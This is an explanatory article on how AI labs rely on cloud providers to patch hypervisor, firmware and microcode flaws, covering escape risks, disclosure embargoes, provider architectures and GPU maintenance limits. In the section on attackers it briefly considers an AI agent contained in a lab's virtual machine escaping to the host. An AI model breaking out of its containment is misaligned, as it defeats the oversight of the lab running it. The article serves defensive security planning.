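# Hypervisor vulnerabilities and AI labs' dependence on cloud providers to patch them

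## Who patches the machine under a rented AI workload

A hypervisor is software that lets one physical server run several virtual machines and keeps them apart. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google own the servers (hosts) and rely on hypervisors to rent virtual machines (guests) to their customers (tenants). AI labs train and serve many of their models on these servers. When somebody finds a flaw in the hypervisor, or in the processor and firmware beneath it, only the provider can install the fix, and it usually does so without the lab noticing.

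Every cloud customer depends on its provider to patch the hypervisor. An AI lab has more to lose than most, because its model's weights (the numbers that training produces) sit in the memory of rented machines, and an attacker who copies them has the model.

### The layers and who controls them

When a lab trains a model on a rented server with GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic, its code runs inside a guest operating system, usually Linux. The guest runs on top of the hypervisor and the host kernel, the core of the host's own operating system. With KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, these are largely the same program. At a lower level, the processor has its own updatable code, called microcode, and the server firmware, or BIOS, starts the machine. A management controller, a small separate computer on the main board, lets the provider run the server remotely. The network cards,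 storage drives and GPUs each have their own firmware.

Providers call the split of duties over this stack "shared responsibility". Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) operates and patches everything from the host operating system and virtualization layer down to the physical building. The customer patches the guest operating system and whatever runs on it. In outline, a tenant with an ordinary virtual machine stands like this:

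| Layer | Who updates it | What the tenant can see of its version |
|---|---|---|
| Guest operating system | Tenant | Everything |
| Hypervisor | Provider | What the provider publishes |
| Host kernel | Provider | What the provider publishes |
| Microcode | Provider (the chip maker writes it) | A number that the hypervisor supplies |
| Server firmware | Provider | Normally nothing |
| Management controller | Provider | Normally nothing |
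| Device firmware | Provider | Sometimes a number, for a device assigned directly to the guest |

Some tenants rent a whole machine without a hypervisor, known as bare metal. They control the operating system on the main processors, but the provider still controls the firmware. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, a dedicated chip on the main board prevents those processors from updating firmware in bare-metal mode, and a separate controller card stores the whole system's firmware on an encrypted drive. AWS's *Passive communications design* describes how the card also keeps control of the main board through a private link to the management controller.

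A Linux guest can print the microcode version listed in the table, but the processor may be running a different one. *Virtualization of System Resources*, a chapter of Intel's processor manual, says that a hypervisor may discard a guest's attempt to load new microcode and then return the version number the guest expects. A guest could therefore try to update its processor, read back the right number, and still be running the old microcode.

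VMware's ESXi hypervisor, for example, does not allow microcode patches from inside a virtual machine, according to Broadcom's *Microcode patch warning*. It also saves the microcode version number first shown to a guest and restores it whenever the guest moves to another host. In the example from Broadcom's *Microcode revision of guest OS is different from Microcode revision of ESXi*, a guest starts on a host with revision 0x5003302, moves to one with revision 0x5003901, and goes on showing the older number indefinitely. Broadcom classes this as expected behaviour. The old number makes a patched host look unpatched. A move in the other direction would presumably make an unpatched host look patched, which is worse. A tenant who wants evidence of a patch therefore can't rely on this number and needs attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of the versions it runs.

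### What an escape gives an attacker

A hypervisor relies on the processor to keep guests separate. Each guest runs directly on the processor's cores and can access only the memory that the hypervisor has assigned to it. When a guest attempts a privileged operation, the processor stops it and transfers control to the hypervisor, which checks the request and either carries it out or imitates the result. A mistake in the code that handles these requests can let a guest take control of the host, which is called a guest-to-host escape.

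The severity of an escape from a virtual machine depends on where the flaw is. Felix Wilhelm of Project Zero, Google's security research team, explained this for KVM, the hypervisor he said almost all large cloud providers except Azure use. Part of KVM runs inside the host kernel, and each virtual machine also has an ordinary process outside the kernel that imitates hardware such as disks and network cards. When Wilhelm wrote, most publicly known flaws were in QEMU, the standard program for that outer process. A provider can sandbox this process, so an attacker who breaks into it must still escape the sandbox. KVM itself has no comparable protection, and an attacker who runs code in the host kernel controls the whole machine. Nested virtualization, in which a guest runs its own hypervisor, exposes more code to attack because the host must faithfully imitate the processor's virtualization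 instructions. Wilhelm considered this difficult to get right, and KVM enables nested virtualization by default.

Whoever controls the host can normally access every guest on it. With KVM, each virtual machine is a Linux process, so an administrator, or an intruder with the same powers, can inspect a guest's memory by dumping the memory of that process. In a lab's guest, that memory may hold model weights, training data, and the keys and passwords the guest uses to reach the lab's other systems. Weights in use sit largely in the GPU's own memory, but this is not reliable protection, because the hypervisor also assigns GPUs to guests. Some designs reduce the damage. AWS keeps the keys for disk and network encryption on separate cards that the main processors can't reach, and a confidential virtual machine has its memory encrypted to keep the host's own software from reading it.

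The obvious starting point for an attacker is a co-tenant, another customer's virtual machine on the same server, which anyone with a credit card might rent. Not every lab machine has co-tenants. Microsoft distinguishes shared hosts from dedicated hosts, where one customer owns all the virtual machines, and also sells large "isolated" machines. A virtual machine that uses all the GPUs in a server for training probably has no co-tenants, but the lab's smaller machines, which prepare data or answer web requests, may well have some.

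An intruder may also already be inside the lab's own virtual machine, through a stolen password or a poisoned software package, and have access to its secrets. Escaping to the host adds access to the lab's other virtual machines there, a position beneath all of the lab's monitoring, and perhaps a way further into the provider's systems.

The hostile party could also be an AI agent, a model that runs commands by itself, which the lab is containing in a virtual machine. This worry was fairly speculative until recently. In April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) called Anthropic's new model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". A month later, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could turn flaws into working pieces of an attack and join them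 into complete chains. A lab that tests such a model in a rented virtual machine relies on the cloud provider to maintain the hypervisor that contains it. Paying for a dedicated host removes the co-tenants, but doesn't protect against an agent or intruder that starts inside the lab's own virtual machine.

### Why the boundary is the virtual machine

Labs also separate workloads with containers, which are lighter than virtual machines. A container is a group of processes with its own view of the files and the network, but it shares a kernel with the other containers on the machine. Each process can make hundreds of kinds of request to that kernel, whereas a hypervisor exposes a much smaller interface to its virtual machines. A serious flaw in how the kernel handles any of these requests may compromise every container on the machine.

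For this reason providers do not trust containers to keep customers apart. When researchers disclosed three flaws in runc, a program that starts containers, AWS wrote in *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025) that it "does not consider containers a security boundary" and that the flaws created no risk between customers. AWS warns that when a customer runs several containers on one virtual machine, one container can potentially reach the others' data and credentials. When AWS itself runs containers for many customers, it puts them in small virtual machines using a program called Firecracker, as described in its *Serverless and Containers*.

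An agent in a container inside a rented virtual machine is therefore isolated by both the container and the virtual machine, and the lab is responsible for the container. Patching that layer can be slow too. AWS published its runc bulletin on 5 November 2025 and promised a patch by 25 November for HyperPod, its service for large training clusters. Customers then had to update the cluster software themselves.

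### From discovery to the last patched host

A typical flaw in a hypervisor goes through these stages:

1. A researcher discovers it.
2. The researcher reports it privately to whoever maintains the software.
3. An embargo begins, a period in which only selected parties know of the flaw.
4. The maintainers write a fix.
5. Providers deploy the fix on their hosts.
6. The maintainers disclose the flaw publicly.
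7. A provider patches its last host.

The last two can come in either order.

Xen, an open-source hypervisor, has unusually explicit rules for disclosing and patching vulnerabilities. The Xen Project's *Security policy* usually allows one working week to prepare an advisory and patches, then two working weeks between sending them to a predisclosure list and publishing them. The list consists of significant distributors and operators of Xen, so a lab that only rents machines would not ordinarily be on it. The dates are negotiable, but the discoverer can insist on publishing sooner. If somebody is already exploiting the flaw, the policy is to publish immediately.

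Being on the list does not automatically permit a provider to patch. Visible changes on a public cloud could reveal the flaw, so Xen Project advisories state whether members may deploy the fix during the embargo on systems with untrusted guests. Providers are also limited in what they may tell their tenants. In a 2012 message on improving the process, *Security vulnerability process, and CVE-2012-0217*, the Xen security team mentioned a provider that had told users their machines would move because of "a vendor issue", with details to follow in a few weeks. The team thought this was fine. As a starting point, it proposed that providers could reveal that an issue existed, its reference numbers and the planned disclosure date. They could not reveal its impact or which systems were vulnerable, the details a tenant most wants to know.

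### The exposure window

What matters for the lab's security is how long an attacker could have used the flaw on the particular host under its workload. Write $t_{\text{patch}}$ for the time when the provider patches that host and $t_{\text{exploit}}$ for the time when an attacker can first exploit the flaw. The exposure window is

$$E = t_{\text{patch}} - t_{\text{exploit}}.$$

If $E$ is zero or negative, the fix arrived in time. The date of public disclosure does not appear in the formula, which is easy to forget, because disclosure is usually the one date the tenant knows. Here is an invented example, with the embargo following Xen's usual schedule:

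| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | An attacker finds a flaw and has a working exploit |
| 20 | A researcher finds the same flaw and reports it |
| 27 | The maintainers send the fix to the predisclosure list |
| 30 | The provider patches host A |
| 38 | The provider patches host B, its last |
| 41 | The maintainers disclose the flaw |

The exposure window was 30 days for host A and 38 for host B. The provider could still truthfully announce that all its hosts were safe when the public learned of the problem, because it had finished patching three days before disclosure.

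Now suppose there was no attacker on day 0, and the first exploit came from someone who studied the published patch and had it working by day 43. Host B's window is then 38 − 43 = −5 days, so it was never exposed. The provider did the same work in both cases, and every date a tenant could check is also the same.

Even the provider generally doesn't know $t_{\text{exploit}}$, though it sometimes has a lower bound. The KVM flaw that Wilhelm described became exploitable with a particular Linux kernel version, and he found it about five months later, so nobody could have exploited it for longer than that before he found it. He thought most real deployments were never exposed because they ran older kernels. For the many flaws that have been in the code for years, the bound still allows for years of exploitation.

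### Three ways to fix a host

The simplest way to patch a host is to stop its guests, install the update and reboot. A reboot lets the provider update every layer, including the processor's microcode, which can then load before the first BIOS instruction runs, as Intel prefers. But a tenant's training job loses any progress it has made since it last saved its state.

Live migration avoids most of that disruption by moving a running guest to another host. Google Cloud's *Live migration process during maintenance events* describes three phases. First, the guest keeps running while the system copies its memory to the new host and tracks which pages change. Then the guest pauses, typically for much less than a second, while the system copies the remainder. Finally, the guest resumes on the new host, and the old host may forward its network traffic for a while. Migration doesn't patch the old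 host, but it lets the provider reboot it and update any part of it. Live migration can therefore help deploy a fix at any layer, provided there is a patched machine to move the guest to.

In live patching, the provider changes the host's software while the guest stays on the same host. The Linux kernel documentation's *Livepatch* describes a scheme in which the kernel redirects calls from a faulty function to a corrected copy. The kernel switches tasks over one at a time, when it is safe to do so, for instance when a task is asleep and not in the middle of an affected function. This usually takes a few seconds, though a stuck task can delay the transition indefinitely. kpatch, a tool for building these patches, replaces functions but not data, so a fix that alters a data structure needs rework by somebody who understands the code well.

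Live patching mostly applies to the host kernel and the hypervisor. In a post from about 2019, Microsoft wrote that it applied the vast majority of host operating system updates this way, had made the hypervisor live-patchable in 2018, and was still exploring hot patches for firmware. Providers also use methods between live patching and a full reboot. AWS replaces its entire hypervisor in place and can update the firmware on its controller cards while guests run, and Microsoft can suspend guests in memory, restart the host's operating system and resume them.

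Microcode is more awkward to patch than the other layers. A host can load it while virtual machines are running, but Intel cautions that some parts of an update take effect only after a reset, or only if the machine loads them early enough during start-up. Linux has disabled loading microcode on a running system, known as late loading, by default since version 5.19. *The Linux Microcode Loader*, by Yu, Petkov and Raj, explains why. Two threads on one core share the microcode engine, so one thread may be using an instruction or register while the other is replacing it, with unpredictable results. The kernel can make all processors wait, but certain interrupts still get through. A new version may also remove a feature that running software needs. A provider with its own kernel engineers can turn late loading back on and accept the risk. Its tenants would have no direct way to tell that it had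 done so, or which parts of the update had taken effect.

GPU machines have fewer of these options. Google Cloud does not live-migrate virtual machines that use GPUs or its own TPU accelerators. Microsoft excludes its GPU machines, the N series, from both live migration and the updates that pause guests in memory. If a fix for one of these hosts needs a reboot, the job running on it has to stop.

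## How the large clouds build their hypervisors

The code that imitates devices for guests has usually been a larger and buggier target than the core of the hypervisor. Over the past decade, AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have each rewritten some of this code or moved it off the host's main processors. Their designs differ in how much code a guest can reach and how far an attacker can get after breaking out of a guest.

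### AWS Nitro

EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, originally ran on Xen, with a privileged virtual machine called Dom0 handling devices for all the guests on a server. According to AWS's *The Nitro System journey*, engineers gradually moved Dom0's functions onto separate cards. The C5 machines, released in 2017, were the first to do without Dom0 entirely. They run a small hypervisor derived from KVM.

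The Nitro cards are separate computers inside the server's enclosure, with their own processors and firmware. Each card can present itself as many virtual devices, which the hypervisor assigns to individual guests. Disk and network data then passes directly between the guest and the card. The hypervisor still starts and stops guests, divides up memory and cores, assigns devices such as GPUs and recovers from hardware errors. AWS deliberately left a network stack, a general-purpose file system, peripheral drivers and a shell out of the hypervisor. A guest can therefore attack little besides this small hypervisor and the cards' interfaces.

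An attacker who broke into the hypervisor could reach the network only through the cards. The hypervisor normally waits for commands from the main card, the Nitro Controller, and never initiates communication, so the cards refuse any attempt to do so and raise an alarm. The attacker would also struggle to keep access after a reboot, because the controller verifies the server's firmware before it lets the main processors start, then loads a known-good copy of the hypervisor from a read-only device.

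These barriers mostly protect the rest of AWS. The attacker would already be running on the processors that the other guests use, and none of the barriers protects those guests' memory. The hypervisor keeps guest memory out of its own address space, which AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* says gives it "natural immunity" to L1 Terminal Fault, a processor flaw that leaked data. (*L1TF Reloaded* later tested AWS's hosts against this flaw.) But an attacker who controlled the hypervisor could presumably map the memory back in. If a lab's weights are on that host, their main protection is that the hypervisor is small and so probably has few bugs.

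### The Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS's newest design adds a barrier at this point. Mulligan announced the design to programming-language researchers in *Nitro Isolation Engine* (December 2025), and AWS has since released it on all machines with Graviton5, its own Arm processor.

Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes the engine as a separation kernel, John Rushby's 1981 term for a minimal component that only keeps compartments apart. The ordinary Nitro Hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create, schedule and move, but it no longer runs with its former privileges. It must send a request to the engine for any operation that touches a guest's memory or registers, and the engine checks every request. An attacker who took over the hypervisor would still need a flaw in the engine to read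 another guest's data.

The engineers wrote the engine in a restricted subset of Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. They then proved properties of the engine in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The models and proofs run to about 330,000 lines. For each verified operation, the engineers specified what must be true before and after it, and proved that the code always finishes and produces the specified result. For example, if a running virtual processor tries to switch itself on, the engine must return an error code meaning "already on" and change nothing else.

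Confidentiality needs a different kind of statement, called noninterference. Write $s \sim_o t$ when an observer $o$ cannot tell two states of the system apart, and $\text{step}(s)$ for the state that follows $s$. The requirement is roughly

$$s \sim_o t \;\Rightarrow\; \text{step}(s) \sim_o \text{step}(t).$$

Two machines can have the same value in a public register but different values in a private one. If a program sets the public register to 1 depending on the private value, an observer who couldn't tell the machines apart before that step can do so afterwards. The observer has learned something about the private value, so the program fails the requirement.

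The proof doesn't yet cover the whole engine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues report that it covers the core operations for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility calls and part of the fault handling. It doesn't yet cover the management of PCI devices, which matters for AI because GPUs normally attach to servers as PCI devices. The proof's assumptions include the correctness of the Rust compiler and the hardware, according to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, so a processor flaw that leaks data between guests would fall outside the proof. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs, which would allow them to check how much these gaps matter.

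For now, the engine is of limited use to an AI lab. It can protect data-processing machines or web servers that run on Graviton5, a general-purpose processor, but GPU servers built around Intel or AMD processors don't have it.

### Google's hardened KVM

Google kept KVM but wrote its own program to imitate devices instead of using QEMU. *7 ways we harden our KVM hypervisor at Google Cloud* (Honig and Porter, 2017) explains that QEMU supports many processor types and devices, whereas Google needed one architecture and only a few devices. Google also removed parts of KVM that it didn't use, such as a legacy mouse driver, and limited which instructions KVM imitates. Most of the KVM flaws known at the time were in code that sat in the host kernel for historical reasons, and Google was working to move that code out.

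That account is nearly ten years old. Google has since moved networking and storage work to a dedicated card on its newer machine types, including the C3 and C4 series, according to Google Cloud's *Titanium*. But a guest can still reach KVM itself, and a private device emulator doesn't protect it. Wilhelm (2021) pointed out that an exploit against KVM alone can work on clouds whose emulators are proprietary or heavily modified.

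Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) contains a table of threats and defences, and one of the threats is an attacker who escapes a virtual machine and reaches the others on the same host. Google lists two defences:

- Confidential virtual machines keep the attacker from reading data in use.
- Security chips block lasting changes to the host, which must match its expected configuration before it can run customers' work again after a reboot.

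In the same document, Google says it ties each machine's credentials to its own chip, so an intruder can't use them on another machine. But tenants have to opt in to confidential virtual machines. If a lab uses an ordinary virtual machine, the remaining defences limit how long an intruder stays and how far they spread, but do little to limit what they read in the meantime.

### Azure's Hyper-V

Hyper-V has a small hypervisor that runs directly on the hardware and controls memory. A privileged partition called the root runs beside it, with direct access to the physical devices, and offers virtual versions of them to the guests. In Azure, the root runs a modified Windows called Cloud Host (Pulapaka, 2023, *Azure Host OS Update with Hypervisor Hot Restart*). A guest can attack the hypervisor or the device services in the root, and the device services are the larger target. Microsoft's slides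 put most of the attack surface outside the hypervisor (Joly and Bialek, 2018, *A Dive in to Hyper-V Architecture and Vulnerabilities*).

A flaw disclosed three years later fits that description. *Critical 9.9 Vulnerability in Hyper-V Allowed Attackers to Exploit Azure* (Harpaz and Hadar, 2021) describes a bug, rated 9.9 out of 10 for severity, in the driver for Hyper-V's virtual network switch. The bug allowed an attacker to run code remotely or cause an outage.

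An attacker who controls the root has far more tools available than one inside the Nitro Hypervisor, because the root is a version of Windows with access to the devices. Microsoft therefore puts much of its effort into making the root harder to take over. Its paper *Hypervisor security on the Azure fleet* describes measures that include randomising where code sits in memory, checking that programs follow permitted paths, and isolating the host processes that serve several guests. Microsoft's goal is to make an exploit across virtual machines "infeasible", but customers cannot verify whether it has succeeded.

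Azure's newer design moves device code out of the shared root. *OpenHCL* (Pulapaka, 2024) describes a layer that runs inside each virtual machine with more privileges than the customer's operating system. The layer contains a minimal Linux kernel and a device emulator written in Rust. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the emulator gains control of this layer in their own virtual machine, but still has to break out of the virtual machine. Azure Boost, a companion system, moves network and storage work to dedicated hardware, much as Nitro does.

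Microsoft is introducing these changes one machine series at a time. *Powering Modern Cloud Workloads with Azure Boost* (Uritsky, 2025) announced a new generation of Boost in November 2025 as a preview on v7-series machines, with wider coverage planned for 2026. The new generation lets the Boost hardware access a confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory directly, over an encrypted link. This makes confidential machines faster, but it adds the Boost hardware to what the tenant must trust and Microsoft must patch.

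### Oracle, CoreWeave and bare metal

Oracle also runs network virtualization on separate hardware instead of in the hypervisor, a design it calls off-box virtualization. An attacker who took over an Oracle host would still have to defeat that hardware to interfere with other customers' networks. As with Nitro, this does little to protect other guests on the same host.

CoreWeave, a cloud that specialises in GPUs, runs its customers' containers directly on bare-metal servers. A separate processor on the network card keeps customers' networks apart. With no hypervisor under the workload, there is none to patch and no risk of a guest-to-host escape. But the tenant gets much more direct access to the hardware, and the danger shifts to whatever a previous tenant may have left in the firmware.

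The best-known demonstration of this danger is Cloudborne, which the security company Eclypsium published in 2019. Its researchers rented a bare-metal server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to its management controller's firmware, and gave the server back. When they rented the same machine again, the change was still there. A hostile tenant could have left a back door into the server the next customer rented. IBM responded by rewriting that firmware before giving a server to a new customer.

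Other providers now have their own remedies. AWS's security chip, described earlier, stops a bare-metal tenant's processors from writing to the firmware. Google Cloud describes a threat very like Cloudborne, in which an attacker rents bare-metal machines and searches every peripheral for one that can store malicious code. Google's chips reject unauthorised firmware, and Google restarts the whole machine between bare-metal customers and checks that its firmware measurements match the expected values.

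Such a check only helps for the components it covers, and a GPU server has many components with their own firmware. A lab that rents bare metal from a smaller provider should ask which components' firmware the provider rewrites or checks between tenants.

### Why vulnerability counts mislead

These designs can't be reliably compared by counting the flaws in Xen, KVM and Hyper-V that have a CVE number (the identifier for a flaw in the main public catalogue), because the counts don't measure the same thing.

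Google's record shows that a count of KVM's public flaws can differ widely from a count of emergencies on a cloud provider's hosts. Honig and Porter wrote that by January 2017 Google's team had found and fixed nine flaws in KVM, while the open-source community had found none over the same period that affected Google's cloud. They also wrote that Google's version of KVM had needed no critical security patches in the three years since its virtual machine service entered beta. Both statements can be true, because some of the nine flaws may have been in code that Google had already removed, or may have been less than critical.

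VENOM, a well-known flaw in QEMU, didn't affect Google because Google doesn't run QEMU. But a provider that finds a flaw in an emulator only it uses can fix it without requesting a CVE number, because customers have nothing to install. A private emulator with no publicly recorded flaws may therefore have few flaws, or it may have flaws that nobody outside the provider has seen. Januscape and related flaws show that guests can still escape through KVM, the shared code underneath.

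Xen's record probably looks worse than it should for the same reason. The Xen Project publishes a numbered advisory for each security flaw, including ones that only crash a host or only affect configurations that no large cloud uses. Hyper-V's total includes flaws in the root partition's drivers as well as in the small hypervisor. The 9.9 flaw in one of those drivers counts toward that total, although a guest on a newer Azure machine may send its network traffic straight to the Boost hardware and use the driver much less.

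Severity scores have a similar problem, because they usually apply to the standard product. A lab wants to know whether its guests can reach the faulty code on the provider's hosts, and the design documents are a better guide to that than the score.

### Which of a lab's machines share a host

Large virtual machines used for training usually have a server to themselves. AWS reserves physical cores and memory for each ordinary virtual machine for as long as it stays on the host. In a typical server with two Intel processors, a virtual machine of half the largest size fills one processor, so the largest size fills both and leaves no cores for other customers. AWS gives this example for general-purpose servers, but the same should be true of a GPU virtual machine that takes all of a server's cores. Azure similarly assigns each whole GPU to a single virtual machine, Pulapaka wrote, so one that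 has all eight GPUs in an eight-GPU server leaves none for other customers.

A lab that rents one or two GPUs at a time, for experiments or for serving a small model, gets no such assurance, because another customer may be renting the rest of the server.

The lab's supporting machines are more exposed, and not only the ones that prepare data. The orchestration services that start training jobs and restart failed ones need little computing power, as do the services that store passwords and encryption keys, so a lab will tend to run them on small, cheap virtual machines that share a physical server with many other customers' machines. An attacker who reached the key service could perhaps decrypt a stored copy of the weights without access to a GPU server.

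How much hardware two customers' guests share depends on the type of machine. On nearly all EC2 machines, guests never share a core or its private caches, though smaller guests may share the larger cache that serves a group of cores. EC2's cheapest family, the burstable machines, can run two customers' guests on the same core one after the other, and the hypervisor clears the core's state in between. This works only if the hypervisor clears everything it should, so AWS may have to patch the hypervisor when researchers find a new way for data to remain in a processor.

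AWS also offers Nitro Enclaves, which are useful for handling cryptographic keys. An enclave is a separate virtual machine that takes its cores and memory from a parent machine. Even the parent's administrators can't look inside it, so neither can an intruder who has taken over the parent. But the same Nitro Hypervisor that isolates the parent also creates and isolates the enclave, so an attacker who had escaped into the hypervisor might reach both.

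The simplest remedy is to pay for dedicated hosts. A lab needs far fewer servers for keys and orchestration than for training, so running those services on dedicated hosts should add little to its bill. The machines that hold credentials to everything else would benefit most.

### What a design document can establish

A provider's design document describes the attack surface it intends its hosts to have, which helps a lab judge whether a new flaw is likely to affect it. A Google Cloud tenant can be fairly relaxed about a new escape through QEMU but should ask Google about a flaw in the core of KVM. A bug in a disk emulator is probably irrelevant to an AWS tenant, because a separate hardware card handles disk access.

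An outside review adds some confidence in Nitro's security. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, says that the security firm NCC Group examined Nitro's architecture in 2023 and affirmed all of AWS's security claims. But AWS can replace the whole hypervisor while guests run, and it has had three years to do so since that review. Neither the review nor the design papers identify the version a particular guest runs on today. Google similarly warns that its own hardware paper describes its systems as of September 2024 and that they may change.

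The documents are even vaguer about how quickly the companies patch. AWS says its design allows security updates "regularly and rapidly", and Google wrote in 2017 that it had strict internal deadlines for patching KVM, but neither gave a number of days. Google promised to notify customers of updates where contracts or the law required it.

Google Cloud says its security chips report the firmware version on each machine, and its control systems reject machines with versions it has withdrawn. It says these reports also give it "high confidence" that an urgent fix has reached the machines that need it. A tenant with an ordinary virtual machine normally can't see the reports.

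## Host maintenance and GPU virtual machines

Tenants rarely notice when a provider patches the host of an ordinary virtual machine, but the provider may have to stop a GPU machine, which can't be moved to another host while it runs. The provider therefore gives notice and sometimes lets the tenant choose the time, so an AI lab has some control over how soon a fix reaches its hosts.

### How live migration copies a running guest

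Live migration copies a guest's memory while the guest keeps running, so the system has to resend any pages that the guest changes in the meantime. Suppose the guest has $M$ gigabytes of memory, the network copies $B$ gigabytes a second, and the guest changes $D$ gigabytes a second. The first pass takes $M/B$ seconds and leaves about $MD/B$ gigabytes out of date. After $n$ passes, the amount still to send is roughly

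$$M\left(\frac{D}{B}\right)^n.$$

If a guest has 200 gigabytes of memory and changes 1 gigabyte a second, and the network copies 10 gigabytes a second, the first pass takes 20 seconds and leaves 20 gigabytes that changed during the copying. The second pass leaves 2 gigabytes and the third leaves 0.2, which the system can send in 0.02 seconds. But if the guest changes memory faster than the network can copy it, the remainder never shrinks.

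Google Cloud pauses the guest once further copying brings little benefit. It then sends the last memory pages, the processor state (such as register contents) and the state of the virtual devices. The guest's clock may appear to jump forward by up to five seconds.

### Why a GPU blocks it

This procedure works because the provider's software can read everything it has to send. It controls the guest's main memory, can save the processor's registers whenever the guest pauses, and usually runs the virtual devices itself. But a GPU assigned directly to a guest has its own memory and a lot of internal state, including half-finished calculations and queues of commands. The hypervisor has no ordinary way to read that state or load it into another GPU unless the chip maker provides one.

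Even with such a tool, copying the GPU's memory while the GPU is running would not work. A modern GPU can rewrite its memory at terabytes a second, faster than a network can copy it, so $D$ far exceeds $B$. The GPU can also write directly to the guest's main memory, and a hypervisor that tracks only the CPU's writes will miss those changes.

High-speed network cards cause a similar problem. Training clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other's processor. The card holds the state of each connection, and other machines may be using those connections when the provider wants to move the machine. Google doesn't live-migrate its H4D machines, which it sells for scientific computing, because they use RDMA. It says migration would severely slow the applications and that restarting from a checkpoint, a saved copy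 of the job's progress, works better.

Providers have mostly left GPU and TPU jobs to save their own state. Google Cloud's *Preserve training progress using Autocheckpoint* describes a TPU feature in which the training program saves a checkpoint when it receives the shutdown signal. If the program then exits, maintenance starts immediately. Otherwise, training continues until a five-minute timeout expires.

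The encrypted memory of confidential virtual machines is another obstacle to live migration. Petri's *Confidential Live Migration Enables Secure Azure VM Transfers without Reboots* describes a new Microsoft Azure feature that moves these machines between hosts that have passed attestation. Google supports live migration for confidential machines only on its N2D and C3D series with AMD's SEV encryption. So a lab that chooses a confidential machine to protect its memory from the host may lose live migration even if the machine has no GPU.

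### What happens instead

The table compares the rules for maintenance that interrupts a guest. The Google rows draw mainly on Google Cloud's *Manage host events across compute instances* and *Manage maintenance events with TPUs in All Capacity mode*. The AWS row draws on AWS's *Scheduled events for Amazon EC2 instances*, the Azure row on Microsoft's *Planned maintenance notifications for Virtual Machine Scale Sets* and related pages, and the Oracle row on Oracle's *Setting Instance Availability During Maintenance Events*.

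| Machines | Live migration | What happens instead | Notice of planned work | Tenant's control over timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's large GPU machines (eight-GPU A3, A4, A4X) | No | Stop and restart | 90 days | Can start early |
| Google's other GPU machines | No | Stop, with optional restart | Often 1 hour | Varies by type |
| Google TPUs, All Capacity mode | No | Stop while Google updates the host | About 90 days | Can start early, in whole or in part |
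| AWS machines, including GPU types | None described | Stop or reboot | In advance, by email | Can defer some events up to a deadline |
| Azure GPU machines (N series) | No | Reboot if the update needs one | In advance | On isolated machines and dedicated hosts |
| Oracle virtual machines generally | Where supported | Reboot on another host, or rebuild in place | 14 days | Can reboot within the 14 days |

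According to Google Cloud's *Monitor and plan for a host maintenance event*, the "canReschedule" field in a maintenance notice shows whether the tenant can start the maintenance manually during the notice period. A lab can use this option to get a fix sooner, but it can't postpone the work past the scheduled time. For TPUs, Google performs the maintenance "without exception" after 90 days.

Ninety days is a long time to wait for a security fix, and the wait can be longer. If Google schedules one TPU update today and another a week later, and the tenant starts neither early, the first runs 90 days from today and the second 180 days from today, which is 173 days after Google scheduled it. Google presumably spaces the updates out because customers dislike interruptions, but this leaves fewer chances to install firmware. Its general guidance for GPU machines gives a typical interval of two weeks,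 compared with at least 90 days for the large machines in the table.

According to AWS's *Reschedule a scheduled event for an EC2 instance*, tenants can postpone an event only if it has a deadline, and only up to that deadline. In AWS's sample notice, the tenant could postpone a reboot by about three weeks, from 14 March 2020 to 5 April. Tenants can also define weekly windows for disruptive work, as AWS explains in *Create custom event windows for scheduled events*, provided the windows total at least four hours a week.

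On AWS, a lab that reboots its machine early to get a fix may not get it. AWS's *Manage Amazon EC2 instances scheduled for reboot* distinguishes an in-place reboot, in which AWS works on the host while the guest restarts, from a reboot that moves the guest to another host. If AWS has scheduled an in-place reboot and the lab reboots first, AWS does no maintenance on the host and the event stays open, so the lab loses its running job and the host remains unpatched.

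The tenant can instead stop the machine and start it again. This moves it to a new host and clears the event, but erases the data on any local disks. If AWS has scheduled a reboot that moves the guest, the tenant can often trigger the move early by rebooting. AWS doesn't support early moves for machines that have local disks or use its Elastic Fabric Adapter, the fast network for clusters, and many large training machines have both.

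Azure lets customers control host updates if they use isolated virtual machines, isolated scale sets or dedicated hosts. An ordinary N-series machine doesn't qualify. Microsoft says its memory-preserving updates work for more than 90 per cent of Azure's virtual machines, but the N series is an exception. The limit on live migration is at least six years old, since *Azure M Series Infrastructure Maintenance* (Lawani, 2020) quoted Microsoft documentation that excluded the N series and the H series for high-performance computing.

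### Urgent security fixes

Google and AWS both reserve the right to carry out urgent maintenance sooner than their usual scheduling rules allow. Google labels critical or urgent updates "unscheduled" and says it tries to give as much notice as possible, usually much less than for scheduled work. AWS's *CreateInstanceEventWindow* states that weekly windows don't apply to "expedited" events. It doesn't define the word, but a reboot for a serious hypervisor flaw would presumably qualify. A lab that controls its own maintenance schedule on Azure should ask Microsoft when an urgent fix can override it.

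For its large GPU machines, Google also offers the option of seven days' notice of emergency maintenance instead of a few hours. This option covers repairs after a host error or a report of faulty hardware, so a lab can't assume it would get seven days' notice of a security patch.

Tenants can't reliably tell from the notices whether a stop is for security. Google Cloud gives the reason for planned work as "planned update" or "planned network update", and its reasons for emergency work all refer to hardware failures. A sample in Google Cloud's *Manage host events across reservations* has the label "unscheduled" and the reason "planned update", which may be how an urgent patch would appear. When the work finishes, Google's console can show the machine as "Up-to-date", but this seems to mean only that no maintenance is pending. The tenant has a dated record of the stop but doesn't know which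 microcode or firmware Google installed.

### Which fixes need a stop

Most fixes to the hypervisor itself needn't interrupt a GPU job. AWS can replace the hypervisor while it is running, and Google Cloud applies some lightweight hypervisor upgrades in the background while guests stay on the same host. Google hotpatched KVM flaws in 2026. A provider may be able to fix such flaws as quickly on GPU hosts as on any others, without needing the lab's consent.

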